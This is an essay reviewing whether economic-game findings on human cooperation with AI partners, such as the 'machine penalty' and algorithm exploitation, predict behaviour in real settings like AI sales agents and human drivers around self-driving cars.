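# Carrying findings on human-AI cooperation from economic games to real deployments

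## The games, and how well they have predicted behaviour outside the laboratory

An economic game is an experiment in which the players' choices together determine how much money each of them earns. Economists, psychologists and anthropologists use these games to study trust, fairness and cooperation between people, and many have replaced one of the players with a computer program or an AI. They have repeatedly found a "machine penalty", meaning that people are less cooperative, trusting or generous when they think their partner is a machine rather than a person.

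Suppose the owner of a used car has an AI agent sell it. A buyer learns that she is dealing with an AI, and has to decide how hard to haggle, whether to believe what the agent writes about the brakes, and whether to turn up on the day she promised. If she had played a laboratory game for a few pounds against a program that belonged to nobody in particular, she would probably have been less generous than with a human partner. Here the price is several thousand pounds, and the owner loses money if the buyer gets her way. The game alone is not enough to tell whether she will be less generous here too. Economists were debating whether laboratory results apply outside the laboratory long before AI agents sold cars, because the problem arises just as much when both players are human.

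### Six games

The dictator game is the simplest. One player receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to a second player, who has no say. In the typical study, more than 60% of players give something, and the average gift is about a fifth of the sum (Levitt and List, 2007, *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*).

The ultimatum game adds a veto. The first player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the second can accept the split or reject it, in which case neither gets anything. Most proposers offer between 25 and 50% of the money. Responders often reject offers below 20%, although this costs them the share they were offered.

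In the trust game, the first player sends some of her money to the second, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second player chooses how much to send back. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, used a version with £10 and a multiplier of three, so if the first player sends everything, the second receives £30.

In their public goods game, four players each had £10 and decided at the same time how much to put into a common fund, which the experimenter doubled and divided equally. Each pound contributed returned only 50p to the person who gave it, so a player always earned more by keeping it, yet if all four put in everything, each went home with £20. People who play such a game once contribute about half their money. When the game is repeated, contributions often fall towards zero.

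The prisoner's dilemma is a similar game for two players, who choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the table below, the buyer can pay in full or hold back part of the money, and the seller's agent can report the car's faults or hide them. Each cell lists earnings for the buyer first and the seller's side second.

| | Agent reports the faults (cooperates) | Agent hides the faults (defects) |
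|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays in full (cooperates) | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Buyer holds back money (defects) | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the agent reports the faults, the buyer earns 3 by paying in full and 5 by holding back. If it hides them, she earns 0 by paying in full and 1 by holding back. She therefore earns more by defecting whatever the agent does, and the same is true for the seller's side. If both players maximise their own earnings, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each.

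Changing the bottom right cell from 1, 1 to −10, −10 turns the table into the game of Chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other to see who swerves. Against a player who is sure to defect, giving way is now better than defecting in return (0 against −10). Defecting is still better against a player who will give way, so each player's best move depends on what they expect the other to do. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the better move whatever the other player does.

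### The people around the agent

The car sale contains four roles that come up whenever an AI acts for someone. The owner is the principal, the person or organisation for whom the agent acts. The buyer is the counterpart, with whom the agent deals directly. If the owner has promised the proceeds to her brother, he is the beneficiary, the one who ends up with what the AI earns; often principal and beneficiary are the same person. A cyclist who will share the road with the car next week is a third party, someone who gains or loses from the agent's actions but is neither its principal nor its counterpart. (If the agent may close the sale without asking the owner at each step, it is also her delegate.)

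The payoff table covers two players, with two numbers in each cell. The agent's number can also represent the interests of the owner and her brother, provided the players learn where the agent's earnings go, which varies widely across the more than 160 studies mentioned in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*. The table has no number for the cyclist. Suppose other road users lose 4 on average from a hidden brake fault. The cell where the agent hides the faults and the buyer pays in full then holds 0, 5 and −4, and a sale that looked like a joint gain of 5 is worth 1. Neither player's best move changes, because the loss of 4 falls on neither of them.

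Players can also harm outsiders by cooperating. Two sellers who both keep their prices high are cooperating in the table's sense, and their customers pay more as a result. A public goods game does not help much. It has more players, but everyone who draws on the fund also decides what to put into it, so an experimenter who wants to include outsiders has to add them to the game.

### What "carrying over" can mean

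External validity is the extent to which a result holds for people, settings, treatments and outcomes other than those in the study. A game's result could fail to hold for the car sale on any of these four counts. Students who signed up for an experiment may not haggle as car buyers do. The sale has higher stakes than the game and no experimenter in the next room. The treatment in a game may be a single line on a screen stating that the partner is a computer, whereas the car buyer exchanges messages over several days with a system that writes fluently. The outcome recorded in the game is the number of pounds sent, but the car's owner wants to know the final price and whether the buyer shows up.

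In *Gaming Anthropology*, Naar (2020) asked whether a game gives the same result with other people or in another context. In the studies Naar reviewed, it did not do so reliably. Play differed between countries, between ethnic groups in the same villages, and between students and other adults. Naar also asked whether a person's play matches that person's conduct in daily life under similar conditions, but found no consensus.

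### Levitt and List's case, and Camerer's reply

Levitt and List, both economists at the University of Chicago, built their argument on a small model. A person *i* who takes an action *a* gets utility from two sources:

U<sub>i</sub>(a, v, n, s) = M<sub>i</sub>(a, v, n, s) + W<sub>i</sub>(a, v)

W is the effect of the action on the person's wealth, and M is its moral cost or benefit. The stakes, *v*, affect both W and M. The strength of the social norm against the action, *n*, and the scrutiny under which the person acts, *s*, affect only M. A laboratory combines close scrutiny with small stakes, so M weighs more heavily than it would in most markets, and people appear kinder in the laboratory than they would be in those markets.

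Their best evidence on scrutiny comes from List's work with sports card dealers. The dealers first played a gift exchange game, which is similar to the trust game. A buyer names a price and the seller then chooses the quality, with better quality costing the seller more. The dealers gave better quality to buyers who offered more, though no rule obliged them to. They did so again in the laboratory when the goods were real baseball cards, which professionals graded afterwards. List then sent confederates to the dealers' own stands at a card show to offer different prices. The dealers did not know that anyone was recording the sales. Price and quality were now only weakly related, except where a buyer could have the card graded and might come back. The dealers were the same people in both settings, so the change is hard to attribute to differences between people. Reputation seems to explain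 much of the behaviour that an observer in the laboratory would have credited to fairness.

A dictator game by Hoffman and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Under ordinary conditions, 22 of 48 players gave away at least $3 of their $10. When the experimenter could not tell how much each player gave, 12 of 77 did. Levitt and List note in a footnote that data from two other teams cast doubt on this result.

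The evidence on stakes is weaker. In one comparison, the median offer in a dictator game fell from 40% of the sum to 20% when the sum rose from $10 to $100, but another team saw no perceptible difference between $10 and $40, and a study in Russia found that fairness mattered at both low and high stakes. On self-selection, Levitt and List suspect that volunteers are keener than most people to please a researcher. Card dealers who declined the laboratory session were less generous on the show floor than those who accepted, but the samples were too small for the difference to be statistically significant. Other comparisons count against this suspicion. Chief executives in Costa Rica trusted more and repaid trust more than Costa Rican students, and most of the studies in Naar's review found students less cooperative or less generous than other adults.

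Context may be the hardest of these to deal with, because players bring some of it with them. Rates of defection in a prisoner's dilemma vary widely depending on whether the experimenter calls it the "Community" game or the "Wall Street" game. When Henrich and colleagues took a public goods game to the Orma of Kenya, the players recognised it as a version of the *harambee*, the local collection for a road or a school, and gave generously. In the dictator game, most of the giving disappears if the dictator may also take money from the other player.

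Laboratory games may also understate how kind people are. Levitt and List expect people to be kinder outside the laboratory than inside it when they are among relatives and close friends, or in front of their children.

The economist Colin Camerer replied to Levitt and List in 2010. According to *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments* (Kessler and Vesterlund, 2015), he argued that the differences between laboratory and field change behaviour less than Levitt and List suggest, and that experimenters can usually redesign a study to remove any difference that worries them. He saw no evidence that experiments built to resemble a particular field setting fail to predict behaviour there. More radically, he argued that much laboratory work is meant to find general principles, and that whether a result holds in a particular market matters only for work meant to guide policy.

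Kessler and Vesterlund are not persuaded by the last step, and they seem right, because a principle of behaviour that applied only in the laboratory where it was found would not be general. Camerer's exemption is also no use to a firm deciding whether its sales agent should open with "I am an AI", or to a regulator deciding whether to require it, because both want a forecast. Al-Ubaydli and List replied to Camerer in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics* that strong conclusions about generalising will have to wait for more field experiments, which make randomised comparisons in the setting where the behaviour normally takes place.

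### Do cooperative players cooperate in life?

A more direct way to test whether a game predicts behaviour is to compare how people play it with what the same people do elsewhere. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez did this in 2012 with 363 volunteers at the London School of Economics, who each came in on three days of one week. On the first day they filled in a questionnaire about past good deeds, and on the second they played seven one-shot games. On the third they did an unrelated task, collected £30 in notes and coins, and on their way out met someone in a situation the researchers had staged. Some met a man who needed help carrying boxes downstairs, some met a man who wanted to borrow a phone, and the rest met a collector for a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory itself.

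The researchers computed 48 correlations between decisions in the games and behaviour in these scenes (the five scenes, plus one measure that pooled the three collections). Only one was statistically significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce two or three. Decisions in the games did correlate with one another, so the players were not choosing at random. Three of the eight game decisions also correlated with the questionnaire, though never above 0.2.

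Only 44 to 73 people encountered each scene, so a correlation had to reach about 0.23 to 0.30 to be statistically significant. The study could easily have missed a weak link, but it was less likely to miss a strong one, particularly in the pooled measure, which covered 180 people and also showed no significant correlation.

The wider literature also shows a weak link between behaviour in games and behaviour in the field. The published version, *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games* (2019), added a meta-analysis of earlier work. Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023) report its results in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*: 39.7% of the correlations between laboratory and field were significant, and the average correlation was 0.14. Squaring that average shows that a game accounts for about 2% of the variation in field behaviour. The true share may be lower,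 since Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez point out that researchers are more likely to submit, and journals to publish, a correlation than the lack of one.

Some studies did much better. Rustagi and colleagues (2010) worked with 49 groups of forest users in Ethiopia and used a game to measure how many members of each group were conditional cooperators, people who contribute if others do. Groups with more conditional cooperators managed their forests more successfully. Dean Karlan (2005) had borrowers from a microcredit programme in Peru play a trust game and then followed their loans. Those who had sent back more as second movers were less likely to default. The amount people sent as first movers did not predict better repayment, so Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez list the study as having mixed results. This makes sense, since repaying a loan is more like returning money to someone who took a risk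 on you than like sending money to a stranger. The participants in both studies, unlike the London students, also already faced the field problem in their own lives.

How close does the resemblance have to be? Wang and Navarro-Martinez tried to find out with 440 participants in Barcelona. Some days after the first session, the 392 who came back for a second one left it with €15 in their pockets and crossed a square where a woman was collecting for a charity. In the first session most had played one or two versions of a dictator game with about €5:

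- With another participant as the recipient, the gift in the game correlated 0.21 with the gift in the square.
- With a charity as the recipient, the correlation was slightly lower. People gave freely in this version, including those who later gave nothing in the square: they had donated €1.96 on average.
- When players first had to earn the money by typing in strings of characters, the correlation rose by 0.40.
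- When they also had to put coins into a collector's bucket at the laboratory door, it reached 0.65.

The last step, from typing in a donation to facing a collector, added only 0.07, which could be due to chance. The large increase came from having participants spend their own money. By the last step, the game was almost the same act as the behaviour it predicted, and it predicted little else. The more realistic games were no better than the plain one at predicting who would follow up on an email about volunteering sent a few weeks later. The 0.65 is therefore encouraging for anyone who can copy the field situation closely, but the results count somewhat against the idea that a game measures a person's general kindness.

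Part of the trouble is that nobody had written down what each game ought to predict. Without that, researchers can easily excuse a missing correlation or find an analogy to explain one that appears. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025), in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, collected specialists' expectations as a starting point for later tests. They reviewed 52 papers in the leading economics journals, used a language model to review 433 more from six other journals, and surveyed 89 people from the mailing list of the Economic Science Association, the main society of experimental economists. Nearly half the survey answers for the dictator game concerned charity. The most common answer for the ultimatum game was negotiation, at 23%. For the trust game, the most common answers were finance and investment, and social and household life, at about 19% each. For the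 public goods game, respondents named environmental policy, taxation and social life.

These expectations have not done especially well where researchers have tested them. The specialists most clearly expected the dictator game to predict charitable behaviour, but the London study found no link between the two, and the Barcelona study found one of 0.21 before the researchers changed the game. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla sorted the specialists' answers into 22 categories, which include negotiation and firms' pricing but not road traffic or dealings with machines of any kind. They left out the prisoner's dilemma, and Chicken was not among their games either.

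### Does an effect found in a game recur?

All of that evidence concerns whether a game can identify the individuals who cooperate in life. People often take it as settling whether a treatment effect found in a game, meaning the difference some change makes to average behaviour, will recur in the field. Either can be true without the other. For example, a hundred people's gifts in a dictator game might have no relation to their gifts to a street collector, yet disclosure (telling people that they are dealing with an AI) might still cut the average gift by a quarter in both settings. Or the people who give generously in the game might be the same ones who give generously on the street, while disclosure affects gifts only in the laboratory.

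For AI in use, the main question is whether the effects found in the games recur outside the laboratory. Someone selling a car through an AI, for example, wants to know how the price changes when buyers learn they are dealing with an AI, and has little interest in which buyers are nice people.

This also weakens Levitt and List's criticism. The machine penalty is cooperation with a person minus cooperation with a machine, so if scrutiny makes players kinder to both by the same amount, the penalty doesn't change. Scrutiny distorts the penalty only if it affects one kind of partner more than the other. That is quite possible, since a player may be ashamed to cheat a person in front of an experimenter but not to cheat a program, but it needs to be demonstrated.

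Kessler and Vesterlund make the general version of this argument. They start from a formula used by the economists Armin Falk and James Heckman, Y = f(X<sub>1</sub>, X<sub>2</sub>, …, X<sub>N</sub>), in which Y is the behaviour and the Xs are everything that affects it. An experiment changes X<sub>1</sub> and holds the rest fixed. The *size* of the effect will be the same elsewhere only under strict conditions. The influence of X<sub>1</sub> has to be separable from that of the other factors, and Y has to rise or fall with it in a straight line. For the *direction* to be the same, Y only has to keep rising or keep falling as X<sub>1</sub> grows, and the other factors must not reverse the effect. Kessler and Vesterlund argue that most experimenters claim no more than direction, and that there is hardly any dispute about direction. Levitt and List themselves wrote that the qualitative findings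 of a laboratory probably generalise even where the magnitudes do not.

Some findings from the games also hold outside the laboratory. Andreoni and Vesterlund found in the laboratory that women respond less than men to the price of giving, and the same difference appeared in restaurant tips and in how couples' and single people's donations respond to tax rates. But some effects fade. Gneezy and List paid one group of workers more than they had promised, as a gift, and those workers put in more effort than a comparison group for the first few hours. There was no difference over the following days, which an hour-long experiment would have missed.

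Other laboratory results reverse in the field. In theory and in the laboratory, charity auctions in which all bidders pay their bids, win or lose, raise more money than other ways of fundraising, but in field studies they raised less. Many of the real donors chose not to take part, an option the laboratory players did not have. Dutch auctions, in which the price falls until somebody accepts it, brought in less than sealed-bid auctions in the laboratory but more in a field study. A later experiment traced this reversal to how fast the price fell.

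Kessler and Vesterlund do not count these cases against laboratories, because they think the early experiments left out something important and do not blame scrutiny or self-selection. They say they know of no evidence that the differences Levitt and List identify have ever reversed an effect. That may be true, but it offers limited reassurance to anyone deploying an AI, because effects did reverse with the freedom to walk away and the pace of the exchange, which are among the first things to change when an agent is deployed. A person can hang up on a sales call or ignore the agent's messages. Reweighting the old results to suit a new population, as a transport formula does, cannot account for an option that the game never gave its players. The direction of an effect in a game is a fair first guess at its direction in the field when the game offered roughly the choices people have there,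 but the size of the effect is a poor guide almost everywhere.

### Games with an AI in one seat

The evidence on human players limits what we can expect from games with machines, where even the laboratory results disagree. Citing reviews from 2021 and 2022, Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) conclude in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* that AI does not consistently raise or lower cooperation. They do count the machine penalty as a recurrent finding, along with algorithm exploitation, in which people expect an AI to cooperate and exploit that cooperation more often than they would a person's. But in other experiments the penalty shrinks under some conditions, such as when players can reward and punish one another. Delegating a decision to an AI has made people more generous in some studies and more dishonest in others.

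One experiment in their survey helps explain why the overall results are so mixed. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with either a person or a bot, and told some players the truth about their partner and misled others. This separates the effect of the partner's behaviour from the effect of what the player believes the partner to be. The bots were better than people at drawing out cooperation, but the advantage vanished once players knew they were facing a bot. Two studies of the same program can therefore report opposite effects of AI if only one of them tells players that their partner is a bot.

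Both of the older reviews also predate the language-model agents that now write messages and close deals for their principals. Yasseri and colleagues point out that much of what researchers know about cooperation between people and AI comes from games in which one person plays one machine. Such games may mention the owner of the car only in a line of the instructions, or not at all, and they rarely include the cyclist.

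## Human drivers and self-driving cars

A driver in slow traffic has to decide whether to let in a car waiting to join from a side road. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, asked whether drivers would decide differently if the waiting car drove itself and had no passengers. After nine experiments with economic games, they warned that people might well take advantage of such cars. Other researchers have looked for this behaviour in driving simulators, a field test with real cars and recordings from public roads. Their results are less uniform than those of the games and point to a somewhat different explanation.

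### Exploitation and mistrust

People could cooperate less with a machine because they expect it not to cooperate, or because they expect it to cooperate and see a chance to profit from that, which is called algorithm exploitation. A company that runs self-driving cars needs to know which reason applies, because a long record of considerate driving should overcome mistrust but would make exploitation easier.

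Karpus and colleagues told the two apart by asking players to predict their partner's choice as well as make their own. They recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, and each person played one game once, with either another participant or an AI. Each point was worth two cents. Players who faced the AI read that its developers wanted it to reason much as people do, and it cooperated about as often as human players had.

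The trust game had 403 players. The first mover could end the game with 30 points for each player or let the second mover decide. The second mover chose between 70 points each and 100 points for herself with none for her partner. About 200 people played each of the other three games in the table, in which both players chose at the same time.

| Game and role | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with the AI | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected the AI to cooperate |
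|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first mover | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust, second mover | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

The second movers in the trust game are the clearest case. They already knew that their partner had cooperated, so they had no reason for mistrust, but only 26 of 77 cooperated in return when the partner was an AI, compared with 55 of 73 when the partner was a person. First movers, who could not exploit anyone, cooperated with the AI as readily as with a person.

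In the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, players had to act on what they expected their partner to do. Among those who expected cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, 71% cooperated with a person and 54% with the AI. In Chicken, the figures were 73% and 57%. Players' expectations of the two kinds of partner hardly differed, so mistrust cannot explain the gap. But the evidence from these two games is much weaker than that from the trust game. Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests, and with two-sided tests the overall differences in both games would just miss significance at the usual 5% level. Chicken is the game most like traffic, and players exploited the AI somewhat less when the researchers repeated the game with other descriptions of it.

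Karpus and colleagues included the Stag Hunt to rule out a third motive, the wish to beat a machine. Two players who cooperate in this game get 100 points each. A player who defects gets 50 whatever the other does, and a player who cooperates alone gets nothing. Anyone who expects cooperation but defects gives up 50 points to finish ahead of the other player. Of the players who expected cooperation, only 2 of 82 defected against a person and 7 of 79 against the AI. Karpus and colleagues attribute the small difference to players being less confident in their predictions about the AI. Rivalry may also have contributed a little, but it could not account for a gap of 41 points in the trust game.

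A first mover who cooperates in the trust game may only want the 70 points, and people might feel free to exploit a self-interested partner. Karpus and colleagues therefore designed a game called Reciprocity, which 326 people played. The first player can stop or pass the move to the second, who can also stop or pass it back. If both pass, the first player chooses between $1 for each player and $2 for herself alone. The second player gains nothing by passing the move back and risks losing everything, so passing is an act of kindness. When the second player passed the move back, 43% of first players shared the money with a human partner and 22% shared it with an AI. People who kept all the money felt significantly less guilty if their partner was an AI.

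### The same games in Japan

All of these players came from one American labour market. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) ran the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan, using a translation of the original instructions and the same AI setup. In the trust game, second movers returned cooperation to a person 66% of the time and to the AI 56% of the time. In the prisoner's dilemma, 41% cooperated with a person and 42% with the AI.

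The ten-point gap in the trust game was not statistically significant, but this is only weak evidence that there is no gap, because the researchers calculated that the study had a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed across the two games. There is stronger evidence that the countries differ in the trust game, where the gap between human and AI partners was significantly smaller in Japan than in the United States. In the prisoner's dilemma, the gap did not differ significantly between the two countries.

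Japanese players who had exploited the AI also felt guiltier than American players who had done so, rating their guilt at 2.5 on average on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7. Americans who had exploited a person rated theirs at 1.5. Guilt may have restrained the Japanese players, although the study can show only a correlation between guilt and restraint. A trait common to East Asia is unlikely to explain the difference, since a study in China found that people there considered it more acceptable to mistreat an automated vehicle in traffic than one with a human driver.

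Karpus and colleagues suggest that if the games predict conduct on the road, driverless taxis will catch on in Tokyo before New York. That condition is doubtful, because games have done badly at predicting individual conduct. Still, the study gives companies good reason not to assume that an exploitation rate measured in one country will hold in another. Age, gender, religiosity and experience with game theory made no systematic difference to how people treated the AI, so a transport formula that reweighted the American results by those traits would not have predicted the Japanese ones. Nobody seems to have compared how drivers in the two countries treat self-driving cars, and the road studies below come mostly from the Netherlands and the United States.

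### When pushing ahead pays

Karpus and colleagues gave Chicken the following payoffs in points, with the participant's own first:

| | The other yields | The other pushes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| You yield | 70, 70 | 20, 100 |
| You push ahead | 100, 20 | 0, 0 |

Let *p* be the probability that the other player yields. Yielding then earns 70*p* + 20(1 − *p*) points on average and pushing ahead earns 100*p*, so pushing ahead is better when *p* is above 0.4. A player who put the chance at 0.7 would expect 70 points from pushing ahead and 55 from yielding. Most players were therefore giving up money when they yielded to a partner they expected to yield, and fewer were willing to do so for the AI. If a car is certain to yield, *p* is 1 and pushing ahead earns 30 points more than yielding, twice the 15-point gain when *p* is 0.7.

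On a road, the bottom right cell is a crash, so its payoff is far below zero. If each side loses *K* points in a crash, pushing ahead is the better choice only when *p* is above (20 + *K*)/(50 + *K*). That threshold is 0.8 when *K* is 100 and about 0.97 when *K* is 1,000. Drivers can seldom be that sure a stranger will give way, because the stranger may be looking at a phone, but they could be that sure of a car that always brakes for an obstacle.

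Someone might drive more aggressively around a self-driving car than around a human driver for either of two reasons. They may feel freer to take advantage of a machine, as did the players who exploited the AI while expecting no more cooperation from it than from a person. Or they may feel no differently about machines and treat the car as they would treat a person who was certain to give way.

Adam Millard-Ball of the University of California, Santa Cruz, modelled a game of "crosswalk chicken" between a pedestrian and a car. According to UC Santa Cruz's *driving change*, the pedestrian gave way when the car had a human driver. When the car was self-driving, the pedestrian crossed, certain that it would not be drunk or distracted and would obey the law. UC Santa Cruz adds that self-driving cars would therefore move slowly through city traffic and might sell less well as a result. In *Playing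 Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball (2016) imagined Manhattan, San Francisco and even downtown Phoenix gridlocked by 2050.

The argument depends on people being able to tell which cars drive themselves and believing that those cars will stop. While self-driving and human-driven cars share the road and look alike, a careful pedestrian has to treat every car as if a person might be driving it. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* reports this limit from Millard-Ball's own analysis. The model is based on reasoning about incentives, and Millard-Ball had not tested it when the university described it.

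### Robot cars on a single lane

Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, ran an experiment that falls between an economic game and real driving. They paired 300 people and had each pair steer small robot cars towards each other along a single lane, remotely over the internet, for ten rounds. Drivers earned up to $1.50 a round, and less the longer they took to reach the other end. Leaving the lane to let the other car past cut a driver's speed by 75%. Both drivers were always human, and the researchers varied the safety system in the two cars.

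The most revealing system was automatic steering, which swerved both cars off the lane at the last moment if neither driver had given way. Suppose a clear run is worth 100 and swerving costs 30. Without the system, two drivers who both go straight crash and earn nothing. If the automatic swerve costs only 20, going straight earns 100 when the other driver gives way and 80 when she does not, while giving way always earns 70. A driver then no longer has any reason to give way in a single round. Shirado and colleagues describe this as turning Chicken into a prisoner's dilemma, which isn't quite right, since two drivers who both go straight now do better than two who both swerve. But they still earn less than the average of 85 each would get by taking turns.

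The drivers behaved much as those payoffs suggest. With manual control, one of the two drivers gave way in 34.6% of rounds. With automatic steering, this fell to 4.7%, and no pair took turns. When drivers could send each other the messages "Go ahead." and "Thank you!", turn-taking rose from 5.3% of rounds to 24.7% under manual control but stayed at zero with automatic steering. In another experiment, Shirado and colleagues switched automatic steering off after five rounds, and the drivers still hardly ever gave way.

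Drivers with automatic steering earned more money than those in any other condition, including drivers who had learned to take turns. Losing reciprocity would reduce earnings only where taking turns pays best. The researchers created one such case by adding automatic braking, which made driving straight the slower choice, but drivers still took turns in only 5.3% of rounds.

The experiment shows that people largely stop giving way, even to each other, once they know that a head-on crash cannot happen. A self-driving car that reliably avoids collisions gives every driver around it nearly the same assurance, whatever they feel about machines. However, no player faced an AI, so the experiment cannot show how people treat one.

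### Does the label matter?

If certainty about how a car will behave is what matters, learning that a car drives itself should make little difference to a driver who doesn't know how such cars drive. Experiments with drivers fit this prediction fairly well.

*In the driver's mind* (Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov, 2024) came closest to the design of the games because it changed only what people believed about the other vehicle. In a simulator in Delft, thirty people aged 18 to 35 drove behind a slow car on a two-lane country road and repeatedly decided whether to overtake it before an oncoming car arrived. The same program always controlled the oncoming car, but in one of the two sessions the experimenter pretended to drive it with an unconnected steering wheel.

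Over 3,438 decisions, the drivers were no more willing to overtake in front of the automated car. The estimate was slightly in the opposite direction, and its margin of error excludes an increase of more than about 12% in the odds of overtaking. The study would probably have detected an effect as large as the one in the trust game. But overtaking may be a poor test of exploitation. The oncoming car was 240 or 280 metres away when the driver first saw it, and people overtook no more often even when it braked hard for two seconds. If they did not notice or care what the car was doing, whether it was automated is unlikely to have mattered to them.

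The best field evidence for exploitation comes from a Dutch test in 2020, which Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022) describe in *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*. Eighteen people took part, driving their own cars because of Covid restrictions (*Field test dataset on human driven vehicles' behaviour in mixed traffic*). They met a test vehicle that a person was driving but that the researchers could make look automated. When it looked automated, drivers had smaller critical gaps, meaning they would pull out into a shorter space in front of it, and they merged closer in front of it after overtaking.

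These drivers may have reacted, when the ones in the simulator did not, because they had been told how the automated car would behave. Mohammad and colleagues point out that Soni's team gave participants this information, as did Trende and colleagues, who also found smaller gaps. Three earlier studies that gave no such information found no difference, as Mohammad and colleagues did. Only one of those three was about drivers, at T-junctions, and the other two were about pedestrians. All of this rests on a handful of small studies that differed in many ways, so the comparison suggests this explanation but does not establish it.

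Other work also suggests that how people drive around an automated car depends on what they think of it. Zhao and colleagues (2020) had people drive behind an automated car and found that only those who trusted the technology followed more closely. *Behavioral adaptation of drivers when driving among automated vehicles*, an earlier simulator study, reports that over 90% of participants changed how they drove among automated vehicles, but in different ways. The average effect across such drivers can be near zero even though most of them reacted.

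These results don't fit easily with the idea that people exploit machines simply because they are machines. In the games, a single description of the AI halved returned cooperation, but in these driving experiments the label alone had no detectable effect. One possible reason is that a driver who misjudges a gap may be hurt, whereas a player who misjudges a partner loses about a dollar. By the formula above, a driver who risks a serious crash will not push ahead until he is nearly certain that the other will yield, however little he cares about the other's loss. Exploitation like that in the games would then appear mainly in slow traffic, where a mistake might only dent a door.

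If human drivers respond to a self-driving car's behaviour, they should treat different makes differently. Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, using recordings from the American fleets of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, and Lyft, the ride-hailing company. The recordings covered about 2,600 encounters at junctions where every approach has a stop sign. Cars from both fleets had conspicuous sensors on the roof, but the Lyft cars drove more cautiously. Human drivers on course to arrive second got through first more often when they met a Lyft car than when they met a Waymo car.

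To estimate how aggressively people drove, Rahmani and colleagues also calculated the sharpest braking the second car would have needed to avoid a collision. Where paths crossed and a human driver went first, a Lyft car would have needed to brake at 0.65 metres per second squared on average, and a Waymo at 0.39. They describe this as human drivers bullying the Lyft cars. However, when the second car also had a human driver, the average was 0.61 in the Lyft recordings and 0.53 in the Waymo ones. People therefore treated Lyft's cars roughly as they treated each other, and treated Waymo's more gently. Comparisons between the two fleets are also limited because they recorded in different cities. The results support the idea that a car's driving style affects how people respond to it, but not that people generally drive more aggressively around self-driving cars than around each other.

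### Cutting in on a Waymo

The largest comparison on public roads so far is by Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*. They used Waymo's public motion dataset, in which a Waymo car records its own movements and those of everything around it. In 25,906 clips of about nine seconds each, they found 706 cases where a human driver changed lanes in front of the Waymo and 3,172 where one did so in front of another human driver nearby. They measured the distance from the back of the car cutting in to the front of the car behind.

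The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo and 9.57 metres in front of human drivers. The two distributions overlap a great deal, and if you picked one cut-in of each kind at random, the one in front of the Waymo would have the shorter gap about 57% of the time. With so many events, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and it is in the direction you would expect from the results of the games. It is harder to tell whether drivers were taking advantage of the Waymo.

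If they were, the shortest gaps should also be more common in front of the Waymo. Instead, only 9.1% of cut-ins in front of it left less than 5 metres, compared with 14.4% in front of human drivers. All of the excess was in gaps of 5 to 10 metres. Alhuraish and colleagues think the Waymo's braking may prevent the very shortest gaps. This is plausible, and it would mean that the gaps they measured partly reflect the Waymo's behaviour as well as the other driver's choice.

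Drivers who cut in on the Waymo were also typically going faster, at 51.7 km/h, compared with 37.7 km/h for those who cut in on a human driver. Higher speeds normally call for longer gaps, so the short gaps in front of the Waymo may seem more aggressive. When Alhuraish and colleagues compared only cases in which the car behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h, the median gap was still shorter in front of the Waymo, at 7.51 metres, than in front of a human driver, at 9.25 metres.

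However, matching on the speed of the car behind does not account for the two cars' relative speed. The car cutting in was typically 6.9 km/h faster than the Waymo, and 3.8 km/h faster than the human driver in the comparison cases. Alhuraish and colleagues call this a higher "closing speed" and count it as evidence of exploitation, but a faster car that pulls in ahead is moving away from the car behind. In 91.4% of the Waymo cases, the gap was not closing, so no time to collision could be calculated. A driver who is pulling away can safely accept a shorter gap, so part of the two-metre difference may reflect ordinary good judgement.

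Drivers may also have judged the Waymo correctly. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that people may have learned that the car brakes smoothly and dependably, and adjusted the gap they consider safe. The Waymo slowed by a median of 2.42 km/h in the two seconds after a cut-in, compared with 1.42 km/h for human drivers. Someone who leaves less room in front of a car that reliably makes room has estimated *p* correctly, and might do the same to a human driver known to be just as dependable. The Waymo's passengers are briefly delayed whether drivers are exploiting the car or predicting it correctly, but only exploitation would imply that drivers care less about those passengers because a computer is driving.

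Researchers would need to know what the driver believed to tell these apart. A recording of vehicle positions does not show that, or even whether the driver noticed that the car behind was a Waymo. Some drivers who changed lanes at 50 km/h may have seen only that a white car was behind them.

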